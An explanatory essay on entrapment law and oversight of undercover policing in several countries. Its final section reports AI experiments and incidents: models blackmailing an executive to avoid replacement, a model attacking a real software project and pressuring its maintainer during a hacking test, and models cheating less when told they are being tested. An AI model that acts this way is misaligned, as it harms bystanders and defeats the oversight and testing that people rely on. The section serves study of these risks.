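In *Ridgeway v The Queen* (1995), the High Court of Australia refused to follow the Canadian courts. According to the House of Lords, the Australian court thought that stopping a prosecution made no sense once judges had decided that entrapment was not a defence. Instead, a judge may exclude evidence of an offence that officers brought about by unlawful or improper conduct.

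The facts of *Ridgeway* raised a problem of authorisation more than one of instigation. Ridgeway had wanted to import heroin, but police and an informer committed the crime of bringing it into the country. The High Court excluded the evidence of the importation, and the case against him failed. Parliament responded in 1996 with the first version of the scheme that lets officers commit crimes in a controlled operation.

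English courts more clearly separate whether officers had authority to commit a crime from whether they instigated the defendants' crime. In *Harmes and Crane*, a 2006 case that the Court of Appeal discussed in *Moore*, officers had committed a crime without proper authority, but the court still allowed the prosecution because the defendants had been eager to import drugs.

### The European Court's two tests

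The European Court of Human Rights treats entrapment as a question of whether the trial was fair. In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), two officers asked a man for drugs, though they had no good reason to suspect him and no judge was supervising them. The Court found that the officers had instigated the offence rather than investigating in an "essentially passive manner", so his trial was unfair.

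In *Looseley*, Lord Hoffmann rejected a literal reading of "essentially passive", which would rule out even a test purchase. The Court of Appeal agreed in *Syed* that an officer may take active steps such as offering to buy. Later European cases clarify the phrase. In *Bannikova v. Russia* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights applied what it calls the substantive test, considering whether the authorities had objective grounds for suspicion, whether their agents joined a crime already under way or started one, and whether they applied pressure.

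When the records don't show what happened, the Court applies a procedural test of how the national courts dealt with the complaint. Those courts must examine why the police began the operation, how far the police took part and what pressure they used, and must give the defence a fair chance to argue its case. In *Edwards and Lewis*, a British case, the Court found a breach of the right to a fair trial because the trial judge who decided the entrapment issue had seen prosecution evidence that the defence had not.

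A country can fail the procedural test even if nobody establishes that the police instigated the crime. In *Yakhymovych v. Ukraine* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair because the national courts had not responded adequately to the complaint of instigation. In *Kuzmina and Others v. Russia* (2021), the Court traced entrapment in drug test purchases to structural problems in Russian regulation.

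In *Akbay and Others v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights extended protection against police incitement to people who never met an undercover agent. An agent and an informer had offered a man, N.A., what seemed a safe way to bring drugs through a port. He had no drug contacts, so he recruited others. The Court held that police may have indirectly incited an accomplice if they should have foreseen that their target would involve other people, and if their conduct also determined what the accomplice did. One recruit met this test because the safe route had led him to join. Another did not, because he only moved the drugs onward from a flat after they had left the port, and the police had no part in that stage.

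### What separates an opportunity from instigation

Courts in these countries consider many of the same facts, but give them different weight.

Canadian courts require prior suspicion, and English courts treat it as strong evidence of good faith. The person must be suspected of crime, not just of knowing a suspect. In *Furcht v. Germany* (2014), police approached a man because he was a good friend of their suspect and could introduce them to him, although nothing suggested that the man dealt in drugs. The European Court of Human Rights found that the police had incited him. English law allows some tests without suspicion, because random checks may be the only practical way to police trades such as alcohol sales.

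It helps the prosecution if the defendant made the first move, as Syed did, but police are often allowed to make it. Lord Hutton pointed out in *Looseley* that a drug dealer won't volunteer drugs to a stranger. Moore's lawyer argued that the case depended on Jason's first question about cocaine, but the court gave more weight to how quickly Moore answered it.

Persistence after a refusal is a stronger sign of instigation. In *Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008), a prosecutor turned down a bribe and accepted only after repeated offers, and the European Court found a violation. But a dealer may refuse a stranger out of caution, so Lord Hutton thought officers could sometimes repeat a request. A court therefore has to decide whether the person refused because they were unwilling to commit the crime or because they didn't know the person asking.

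Appeals to pity go further, because they give a person a decent motive for committing a crime. In the English case of *R v Moon* (2004), an officer pretended to be in withdrawal and badgered an addict until she supplied a small amount of heroin. She said she had never supplied anyone before or since, and the court found an abuse of process. Friendship alone is less of a problem. In *R v M* (2011), an officer befriended M, an addict, and bought him alcohol from shops that had banned him. When the officer later asked where he could get drugs, M arranged a purchase. The Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution, mainly because the officer had not pressed M.

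Unusual rewards also suggest instigation. In *Harmes and Crane*, officers asked for an ounce of cocaine as part payment for soft drinks, which halved the price of the drinks. The trial judge stopped the prosecution over that ounce but let the case continue over a later plan to import 200 kilograms, which the defendants had joined for profit. The safe route in *Akbay* shows that removing the risk of arrest can be as tempting as money. Credit can also put pressure on someone. The Court of Appeal criticised Jason for letting Moore run up a debt, because "a creditor has power over a debtor".

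A court can't easily judge whether an officer instigated a crime without a reliable record of what was said. Moore's conversations were taped, so the court could read her replies. In *Moon* the recording failed, and the two sides disagreed about what the officer had said.

### Remedies

A successful defendant gets a different remedy in each system.

| | Who decides | Who has to prove it | Remedy |
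|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Usually the jury | Defendant shows inducement; prosecution proves predisposition | Acquittal |
| Canada | Judge | Defendant, on the balance of probabilities | Stay of proceedings |
| England | Judge | Defendant, on the balance of probabilities | Normally a stay of proceedings |
| Australia | Judge | Matter for the judge's discretion | Exclusion of evidence |
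| European Court of Human Rights | National courts, subject to its review | Prosecution, unless the complaint is wholly improbable | Exclusion of all resulting evidence, or a similar outcome |

A stay ends the prosecution without deciding whether the defendant is innocent. This fits the English and Canadian view that the defendant did commit the crime but the state should not be allowed to punish it. An English defendant can therefore plead guilty and still appeal on the ground that the trial should never have taken place. Excluding the evidence often ends the prosecution too, because an undercover operation may have produced almost all of it.

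The European Court of Human Rights does not accept a shorter sentence as a sufficient remedy for police incitement. In *Akbay*, the German courts had accepted that the police incited N.A. and one of his recruits, and had considerably reduced their sentences. The European Court still found a violation. It said that the German courts should have excluded the agent's evidence and even the two men's confessions, since the men could hardly reveal the full extent of the incitement without confessing. It awarded the recruit €18,000.

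English courts and the European Court in Strasbourg may differ on the burden of proof. The Court of Appeal noticed the problem in *Syed* but did not need to resolve it, because it found no arguable case of entrapment on either view. In a closer case the burden could matter a lot, since the police usually know far more than the defendant about how an operation began.

### A forged driving licence

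Suppose Leo runs a print shop in a street where the police suspect nobody. An undercover officer asks him for a forged driving licence and offers the usual black-market price. Leo agrees immediately. He has a conviction for forgery, but the officer doesn't know that.

In the United States, Leo would almost certainly lose. The officer only asked, which is not inducement, and Leo's quick answer and earlier conviction both suggest predisposition.

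In Canada, Leo would probably get a stay of proceedings. The officer had no reasonable suspicion about him or his shop and was not conducting a bona fide inquiry, so the offer alone was entrapment. His earlier conviction doesn't help the prosecution, because it played no part in the officer's decision to approach him.

The English result is harder to predict. The opportunity was unexceptional, since any dishonest customer might have made the same request. But the House of Lords disapproved of random "virtue-testing", so the judge would want to know why the officer was there. Leo would probably lose if the officer was part of an authorised operation against forgers in the area, but a stay would be a real possibility if the officer had simply decided to test a shopkeeper.

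Now suppose the police had good grounds to suspect Leo of forging licences, but he refused the officer three times. The officer kept coming back for weeks, claiming he would lose his own children if he couldn't drive, and raised his offer to 20 times the usual price before Leo gave in. A Canadian judge would probably still stop the case, because the officer went well beyond offering an opportunity. An English judge would probably do the same, since few customers would beg for weeks and then pay 20 times the usual price.

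An American jury could still convict. Leo could easily show inducement, and his refusals would help him, but the prosecution could use his old conviction to argue that he had been willing all along and had refused only out of caution. With no record and no earlier signs of forgery, he would have a much stronger defence.

### How often the American defence succeeds

Hodgen argues that defendants seldom raise the American entrapment defence, that judges and juries nearly always reject it, and that by 2021 it had not succeeded in any terrorism case since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

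The case of James Cromitie illustrates this criticism. Cromitie was a poor, small-time drug dealer in Newburgh, New York, who met a government informant at his mosque in June 2008. He ranted about Jews and the military but backed away whenever the informant proposed taking action. The informant offered him a BMW and up to $250,000. Cromitie once avoided his calls for six weeks and falsely claimed to be in North Carolina. In April 2009 he lost his job at Walmart, called the informant and said he needed money. He then recruited three other men. The FBI provided fake bombs and a fake missile, and the informant drove the group to a synagogue in the Bronx. Police arrested them there after they planted the bombs.

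The jury rejected all four men's entrapment defences. The trial judge wrote that it was "beyond question that the Government created the crime here", but refused to overturn the verdict. In her view, the jury could find Cromitie predisposed because of his recorded rants, and the other three because they had joined so quickly. An appeals court affirmed the convictions. The decision about the other three is hard to reconcile with *Jacobson*, where a ready response to an illegal offer was not enough to prove predisposition. But Jacobson had received more than two years of government mail before the offer, while the evidence suggested that Cromitie's recruits joined soon after the first approach.

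Entrapment defences may fail because prosecutors drop the clearest cases of entrapment, so mainly weak claims reach a jury. Hodgen accepts that this may explain some of the failures but doubts that it explains cases like Cromitie's. A study of 317 terrorism prosecutions involving informants also found that signs of possible entrapment were common.

Another reply is that convictions are the expected result, because the stings are meant to find willing people before terrorists do. Roth quotes a former terrorism prosecutor who described the aim as finding people who "would jump at the opportunity" to help a real terrorist. This reply is reasonable for someone who accepts the first offer. It is weaker for Cromitie, who accepted an offer of a quarter of a million dollars only after he lost his job. Few real recruiters could match that sum.

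The figures on entrapment defences are also poor. Prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, so successful defences rarely appear in the reported decisions that scholars study. Juries don't usually give reasons, so it is hard to know whether they acquitted because of entrapment or weak evidence. One search of news reports found 95 acquittals based on entrapment in just over 80 cases across 20 years. The defence therefore sometimes works, but nobody knows how many defendants tried it and failed.

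Changing the test for entrapment might not help defendants much. Hodgen finds no meaningful difference in how often the defence succeeds between states whose test focuses on the defendant and states whose test focuses on the police, partly because jurors have little sympathy for people who agreed to plant bombs or abuse children. Hodgen therefore proposes replacing the general defence with statutory rights against particular police tactics.

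## Official counts, inspections and inquiries into undercover policing

Courts review an undercover operation only when a case reaches them and somebody complains. For other operations, the public depends on the totals agencies publish, inspectors who read the files, and inquiries, which usually start after a scandal.

### How many crimes officials authorise

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the body through which senior judges oversee covert powers in the UK, publishes the British totals. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) gives the number of criminal conduct authorisations in 2024 as 658 in a table and 739 in the text, and doesn't explain the difference in either place. The commissioners also received notice of 1,018 people permitted to commit crimes. That figure is higher partly because one authorisation can cover several people.

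Some of these crimes are routine. An informant on state benefits may be breaking the law if he doesn't declare what the police pay him, but declaring it could expose him as an informant, so most police forces that use informants authorise offences of this kind. The other authorisations mainly let sources acquire firearms, stolen property or illegal drugs. The totals don't separate the two groups, so a rise could mean more gun purchases or just more informants on benefits.

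IPCO also counts errors involving covert sources. In 2024 the intelligence agencies reported 17, while police forces and other bodies recorded 14, down from 43 the year before. Most of the 14 arose because officials failed to notice that someone they were dealing with had legally become a covert source. In a few cases, sources went beyond their authorisation and committed crimes. IPCO classes an error as serious if it significantly harmed someone and the public interest requires telling that person. It classed none of the 2024 errors as serious. Its report for 2025, published in October 2026, lists four serious errors, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

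Canada's zeros for 2024 are harder to interpret because the counts exclude most of the crimes that officers approve for themselves, and the RCMP also omits anything that might compromise an ongoing investigation. A long undercover operation could therefore involve reportable crimes throughout 2024 without affecting that year's figures.

Australian agencies publish more about individual operations. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission (ACIC) is one of three federal agencies that can authorise a controlled operation. Its *Controlled Operations Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) records that its officials granted five authorities in the year to June 2025 and refused none. For one earlier operation, the report names the official who approved it and gives the time of approval as 9:12 am on 29 August 2023, four days after the application.

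The public version omits two operations entirely and parts of four others. The minister removes material on the advice of the agency's head, for instance to protect a person or a prosecution. Some of it is published later, as happened with the August 2023 operation, which the agency had previously withheld in full. But parts of the record are still secret for operations as old as 2002–03.

The FBI's totals became public through freedom of information requests. USA Today reported in 2013 that the bureau had let informants break the law 5,658 times in 2011, or about 15 times a day. The Daily Dot later obtained further reports and put the total for 2011 to 2014 at about 22,800. The 2011 document did not describe the crimes or their seriousness. It also left out crimes that informants committed without permission, which would be more useful for judging whether handlers controlled their informants.

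| | Period | Authorised | Refused | Missing from the published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (IPCO) | 2024 | 658 or 739 authorisations | Commissioners have no power to refuse | Breakdown by crime and agency |
| Canada (RCMP) | 2024 | None in the reportable categories | Not reported | Most crimes officers approve themselves; sensitive open cases |
| Australia (ACIC) | 2024–25 | 5 operations | None | Two whole operations and parts of four |
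| United States (FBI informants) | 2011 | 5,658 instances | Not reported | Kinds of crime; unauthorised crimes |

The FBI counts instances of lawbreaking, while a single Australian authorisation can cover many unlawful acts by many people over several months. These numbers are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the countries.

The number of refusals is a poor measure of how strict the officials are. IPCO recorded 482 renewals of undercover deployments at the 12-month stage from 2020 to 2024, and the Judicial Commissioners refused none of them. The commissioners may be too willing to agree, but inspectors also examine each operation about three months before the deadline, which gives the police time to fix or abandon a weak case.

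The number of applications sent back for more work may be a better measure of IPCO's scrutiny than the number rejected. In 2024 its staff rejected only 65 of about 320,000 applications for communications data, such as records of who phoned whom, but sent back some 29,000, or 9%. IPCO's tables have no equivalent figure for criminal conduct authorisations, so outsiders can't tell how often a commissioner's concerns led an agency to change its plans.

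### From a file to a finding

In 2024 IPCO inspected every undercover police unit in the UK. At each one, an inspector interviewed staff, completed a questionnaire and read the files of selected operations, including the authorisations and risk assessments.

Inspectors check whether the wording of a criminal conduct authorisation sets the clear limits that the code of practice requires. They found that some authorisations described the crime only in general terms. Some informants' files contained no evidence that handlers had explained the limits again when they renewed the permission. A source who has only a vague idea of the limits can easily break them. Overall, IPCO judged compliance to be good and made 17 recommendations, all of which the police lead for undercover work accepted.

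Inspectors review every case in which the source is under 18. There were four such cases in 2024, all involving sources aged 16 or 17. IPCO found none of the authorisations inappropriate, but it pointed out that permission for a child to commit a crime can't extend to the child's parents. It also said that officials should not consider cost-effectiveness when deciding whether to use a child as a source.

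In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman inspects each agency's records of controlled operations at least once a year. An inspector could use the file on the August 2023 operation, for example, to check whether the official had the power to approve it, whether the authority identified everyone who took part, and whether anyone broke the law after the authority expired. The condition on inducement is much harder to check, because the file can show that the official considered it but not whether the official's prediction about the target was right.

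Inspectors also need access to the files. In 2023 the then Foreign Secretary withheld some documents from the British commissioner, the first time any public authority had done so. The government released them in September 2024, after the commissioner challenged the decision.

A correct finding can take years to have an effect. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reported that GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, had lost track of thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other devices. The commissioner said that people had raised the underlying problems several years earlier.

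Funding also limits IPCO's oversight. Its budget for 2025–26 was about 4% lower than the year before, although applications to extend undercover deployments had risen from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten in 2024. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

### MI5 and Agent X

Agent X was a right-wing extremist who worked as an informant for MI5, the UK's domestic security agency. A BBC investigation found that he had abused two former partners and that, to terrorise one of them, known as Beth, he had told her he worked for MI5. The BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* reports that he also attacked Beth with a machete.

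British agencies normally neither confirm nor deny that someone is an informant. In June 2020, however, MI5's head of communications told the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone that X was one, to try to stop a story about X. In early 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court to prevent the BBC from naming X. A senior MI5 officer, Witness A, gave evidence that MI5 had kept to its usual policy in its dealings with De Simone, which was false.

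The false statement affected how much of the case the court heard in secret. MI5 also relied on it when Beth brought a claim against the agency in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, and again when she challenged one of the tribunal's rulings. The court learned the truth only because De Simone produced notes and recordings of his conversations with the head of communications.

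MI5 commissioned two investigations, one internal and one by a former senior government lawyer. The investigations concluded, in essence, that staff had made mistakes but had not deliberately misled anyone. In July 2025, three High Court judges found "serious procedural deficiencies" in both investigations and declined to rely on them, in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025). The judges put off deciding whether anyone should face contempt of court proceedings and called for a new investigation under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

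MI5 had misled the commissioner's office too. The office's inspectors examined MI5's files on X in 2022 and found serious failings, according to the Centre for Women’s Justice's *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings’ by MI5 to manage the risks*. Their draft report correctly said that MI5 had disclosed X's status, but they removed this finding because MI5 assured them it was wrong. The final version referred instead to an agreed plan not to disclose his status, according to De Simone's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*. IPCO told the BBC that it had been "misled into amending" the draft.

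Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner, led the new investigation. His findings appear in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). The officer who spoke to De Simone knew throughout what he had done and failed to report it. Others at MI5 also knew, but they let a false account become accepted. The file on X contained evidence that should have prompted more questions. MI5's lawyers didn't explain the duty to be candid with the court because they had assumed that everyone who contributed to the witness statements understood it.

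Goldring also found that nobody had obtained proper authorisation for the head of communications to tell De Simone about X, contrary to what the High Court had understood.

The consequences have been limited. MI5 apologised and paid Beth compensation, and the Home Secretary promised tighter oversight (Lawless, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi*, 2026). In November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest. The police can still pass evidence of other offences to prosecutors (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026).

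Green, in *Spies and judges*, criticises several of the court's reasons. The judges said a fine would take money away from fighting terrorism, but courts regularly fine water companies that could have spent the money on preventing pollution. They also said they were badly placed to test the evidence, but testing evidence is a court's job. Green accepts that the judges couldn't just adopt Goldring's findings, some of which were disputed. That is a good reason for the court to hear the evidence itself, but it doesn't seem to justify doing nothing.

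The case reveals little about how MI5 authorises crimes, but it shows how heavily every other safeguard depends on the agency's honesty. Nobody has suggested that MI5 gave X permission to abuse anyone, and a count of authorised crimes would not include what he did to Beth. In December 2025 the commissioner said that inspections continued to show "robust compliance standards" (IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report* (2025)). That may well be true of the files his inspectors read, but in this case the people who explained the file gave the false information.

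### James Bulger and the FBI's informant files

The best-known American failure involves James "Whitey" Bulger, who led a gang in Boston and was an FBI informant from 1975 to 1990. The bureau wanted information about the Italian Mafia, a rival of Bulger's gang. His handler, John Connolly, protected him from other investigators and leaked to Bulger the names of people informing on him.

Some of those people died as a result. In 1982 Bulger shot and killed Brian Halloran, who had been talking to the FBI, and Michael Donahue, a neighbour who was only giving Halloran a lift home. Connolly warned Bulger before Bulger was indicted, and Bulger was on the run from the end of 1994 until 2011. In 2013 a jury found that Bulger had taken part in 11 murders. Connolly went to prison for racketeering and later for his part in another murder.

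In 2004 a committee of the House of Representatives published *Everything Secret Degenerates*, a report on the FBI's use of murderers as informants in New England. It described officials who had protected killers for decades because they valued the information the killers provided. A requirement for written approval is little use in such a case, because the handler writes the file and has reasons to leave things out.

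The Justice Department tightened its rules on informants in 2001, partly because of Bulger. Handlers had to review regularly whether an informant was suitable, warn him about the limits of his permission and get approval in advance for any crime he was to commit. When the department's Inspector General checked 120 informant files for the 2005 review, he found at least one breach of the guidelines in 87% of them. The breaches included missing warnings, late reviews and permission granted only after the crime.

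A file with one late form counts as a breach, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that most informants were out of control. But late permission is more than a clerical problem, because an official who approves a crime after it has happened can no longer prevent it and will find it awkward to refuse.

### The Undercover Policing Inquiry

The British government set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015 to examine undercover work in England and Wales since 1968. Much of its work concerns the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police that infiltrated political groups for 40 years. The squad's officers lived under false names for years, and many took the identities of dead children. Several deceived women into long relationships, and one had a child with an activist who didn't know he was a policeman. The squad also gathered information about the family of Stephen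 Lawrence, a black teenager murdered by racists in 1993, while the family was campaigning for justice.

In June 2023 the inquiry's chair, Sir John Mitting, published an interim report on the years up to 1982. He concluded that the results did not justify the squad's methods, and that the squad would have been closed quickly if the public had known about them. Senior officers and Home Office officials knew the squad existed and kept it going. In some sense, then, a committee of senior people had approved the work, but nobody had seriously asked whether it was worth what it did to the people under surveillance.

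Hearings on the squad's work after 1982 began only in July 2024, nine years after the inquiry started. By then, some of the officers and many of the people they spied on had died. Inquiries that look back half a century have to rely on old memories and whatever documents the police kept.

Secrecy also affected trials. In 2011 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 20 environmental activists because the defence had never received recordings made by Mark Kennedy, an undercover officer from a later national unit. The activists had planned to occupy a power station, and the recordings supported their case. Activists had exposed Kennedy the year before, after his girlfriend found a passport in his real name.

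### Harm to outsiders

Michael Donahue and Beth were not targets of an investigation. In *Sting Victims* (2015), Elizabeth Joh and Thomas Joo gave that name to people in a related position, third parties harmed by undercover operations. Unlike a defendant, who can complain to the judge at trial, an outsider has no trial at which to complain and may never learn that the police were involved.

Operation Fast and Furious shows how large this harm can be. From 2009, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) in Arizona watched suspected traffickers buy guns and often chose not to seize them, hoping to trace the buyers' links to Mexican drug cartels. The suspects bought about 2,000 guns, and the agents lost track of most of them. In December 2010, an armed gang looking for drug smugglers to rob killed a US border patrol agent, Brian Terry, and investigators found two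 of the guns at the scene.

The operation differs from a typical reverse sting because the agents didn't sell the guns themselves. But in both cases, officials decide to let something dangerous out of their control in the hope of learning more. Nobody can say how many people the missing guns injured in Mexico, since police there would have to recover and trace each gun. Such harm is easy to leave out of an assessment because it happens far away and long after the operation has ended.

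### The stash house stings

The ATF has also run stings around drug robberies in which both the house and the cocaine are made up. An undercover agent poses as a drug courier with a grudge against his employers. He tells the target that they keep a large amount of cocaine in a guarded house and invites him to put together a crew to steal it. Agents arrest the crew when they turn up with guns.

Because the cocaine is imaginary, the agent can name any quantity. Under federal law, a conspiracy involving five kilograms carries a minimum of ten years in prison, so naming a larger quantity can greatly increase the sentence without making the defendant any more dangerous.

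The ATF argues that only people prepared to commit an armed robbery would accept the offer, and that it is safer to arrest them at a fake robbery than after a real one. Many of the defendants had violent records. But the chance to steal a fortune in cocaine with an insider's help is far better than any offer most robbers will ever receive, and someone who accepts it might never have found such an opportunity without the government.

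The agents' choice of targets was also disputed. In 2014 USA Today reviewed court and prison records from across the country and found that at least 91% of the people imprisoned after these stings were from racial or ethnic minorities. Defendants in Chicago argued that this reflected discrimination, and each side hired an expert. Much of the argument was about which group to compare the defendants with. The share of minority defendants looks extreme compared with a city's whole population, but less so compared with people convicted of robbery or drug offences, and those convictions may themselves reflect where the police choose to look.

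In 2018 Chicago's chief federal judge, Ruben Castillo, declined to dismiss the charges but wrote that stash house cases should end. Prosecutors there then offered many defendants much lighter sentences. The figures were available only because defence lawyers spent years demanding records, and no official report had counted whom the stings targeted.

### The missing comparison

Nobody has shown that formal authorisation makes undercover work safer. A fair test would compare authorised operations with similar unauthorised ones, which agencies have good reason to hide.

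A few errors come to light by accident. In 2022 and 2023 contractors for the British housing ministry used covert sources, with a cover story, to gather information about unsafe cladding on residential buildings. The contractors' intermediaries spoke to 17 people. The ministry had no authorisation and no policy on the subject. Lawyers and officials eventually recognised the problem, and the ministry reported itself to IPCO. The error figures would omit a ministry that never noticed its mistake or chose not to report it.

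A comparison over time isn't possible in the UK either, because there is no public count of the crimes that agencies let sources commit before the first criminal conduct authorisations in August 2021.

Some safeguards had little practical effect. Officials approved crimes after they had been committed, despite the FBI's approval rules, and MI5 misled two courts and its own inspector, despite its duty of candour. Other safeguards made some difference. After the 2022 inspection of the Agent X files, IPCO demanded immediate changes to how MI5 handled its sources, and later inspections checked whether MI5 had made them.

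In the worst cases, though, people outside the agencies supplied the decisive evidence. De Simone had his recordings, and Kennedy's girlfriend found the passport. These cases may make inspectors look worse than they are, because problems that inspectors fix quietly rarely become scandals. IPCO could help outsiders judge its oversight by publishing how many criminal conduct authorisations its commissioners questioned each year and how many of those the agencies then changed or cancelled. These totals would be unlikely to identify a source.

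## Experiments and incidents in AI testing

A court hearing an entrapment claim has to guess what the defendant would have done if the police had not been involved. AI testers can get closer to an answer by running a scenario hundreds of times, removing the threat or the reward, and running it again on an identical copy of the model. If the bad behaviour disappears, it depended on what they removed. Few testers have made this comparison carefully, and some of the best evidence comes from tests that went wrong and affected real people.

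### The blackmail study

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* extended the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 to 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the researchers gave the model a goal, such as promoting American industry. The model then read emails showing that the company was changing direction and that an executive, who was having an affair, was about to replace the model with another one.

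In repeated runs of a single scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The Jerusalem Post reported misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios, which makes the result sound broader than it was.

The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. When they removed both as a control, no model blackmailed anyone. When they kept the threat but told the models that the replacement would share their goals, nearly all of them still attempted blackmail in some runs. To study a conflict of goals without a threat, the researchers used a different test, in which the model could leak company secrets to a competitor. Models from every developer leaked secrets at least occasionally. In the control version of that test, only Gemini 2.5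 Flash leaked any.

The control shows that these models blackmailed people under pressure the testers had created, not merely because they had found out about an affair. That doesn't excuse the models, because a trustworthy assistant would have refused under the same pressure, and GPT-4.1 refused in a fifth of runs. A more useful comparison for an employer would keep the threat and add a legitimate way to respond to it, such as an appeal to another manager. Claude Opus 4's reported preference for ethical means suggests that it would blackmail less often in that test.

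Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic believes Claude's blackmail threats came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If the explanation is right, the model already had the tendency, and the scenario brought it out by resembling the stories in its training data.

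In an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, found a pattern of internal activity that it called "desperation". The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely, according to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*. The name describes when the pattern appears and doesn't establish that the model feels anything.

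### The comparison with ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that scenarios like this one make the result more likely. It reviews research on AI "scheming", the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Those attempts looked successful until the psychologist Herb Terrace went through recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and realised that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

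Critics of the blackmail study point out that, according to its own supplementary materials, the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The study therefore shows that models can produce blackmail but reveals little about how often they would do so in a less contrived situation. The critics compare the model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't predict what he will do off stage.

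They also make a broader complaint about controls, that many studies report only that a model sometimes behaves imperfectly, which is to be expected of any system whose outputs vary at random. In one study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which is good evidence of cheating. But the researchers' definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad chess.

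Summerfield and colleagues also suggest repeating the test with a harmless scenario that has the same structure. For example, a model could be instructed to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. If its choice varies as much as other models' choices between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown result may only show that contradictory instructions produce inconsistent behaviour.

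The criticism that studies lack controls doesn't fit the blackmail study well, since that study had a control, and the group accepts that not every criticism applies to every paper. The criticism that the scenario is contrived is harder to answer. Researchers can use a control to identify which part of the scenario produces the blackmail, but not to learn how often a real office would have an assistant facing shutdown, a compromising secret and no one to appeal to.

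The group also replied to objections it expected from other researchers, including that a single example is enough when the aim is to find the worst that could happen. It agreed that examples can reveal a risk, but said that only repetition can show whether the behaviour is a stable tendency. A tennis player who once calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake.

Another objection is that scheming could be catastrophic, so researchers should accept weaker evidence of it. Those who defend a stricter standard reply that this would lead to groupthink and damage the field's credibility. They are right about how to estimate the risk, but a government can take precautions against a small risk of disaster without exaggerating it.

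A further objection is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous even if it is not inclined to scheme. The group thinks a model without that inclination poses a very different danger, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is less reassuring when the instructions come from a criminal rather than the developer.

The group concedes that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish before running every control. In 2026, models also began to misbehave in tests whose designers were not looking for misconduct.

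### A hacking test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave it internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

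In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

The set-up explains much of this, because AISI had told the model to attack something and had given it a route to the outside world. But nobody had told it to attack a bystander, and it stayed within the test in most runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the evaluation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

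Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A sincere mistake about who was real would be a fairly good excuse, but it doesn't seem to fit these cases. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, although the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which testers had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In a related experiment afterwards, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where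 nobody is asking for a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for attacks on strangers' computers, but a milder version of the same fault could still occur in ordinary work.

### Changing one line

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in November 2026 that varied only whether the model was told it was being tested. The task had a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. With the original instructions, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

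Most of Fable 5.2's cheating disappeared when the line was added, even though the task, the reward and the difficulty of doing the work honestly stayed the same. A tester who used only one of the two versions would have reported either that the model cheats in a third of runs or that it rarely cheats.

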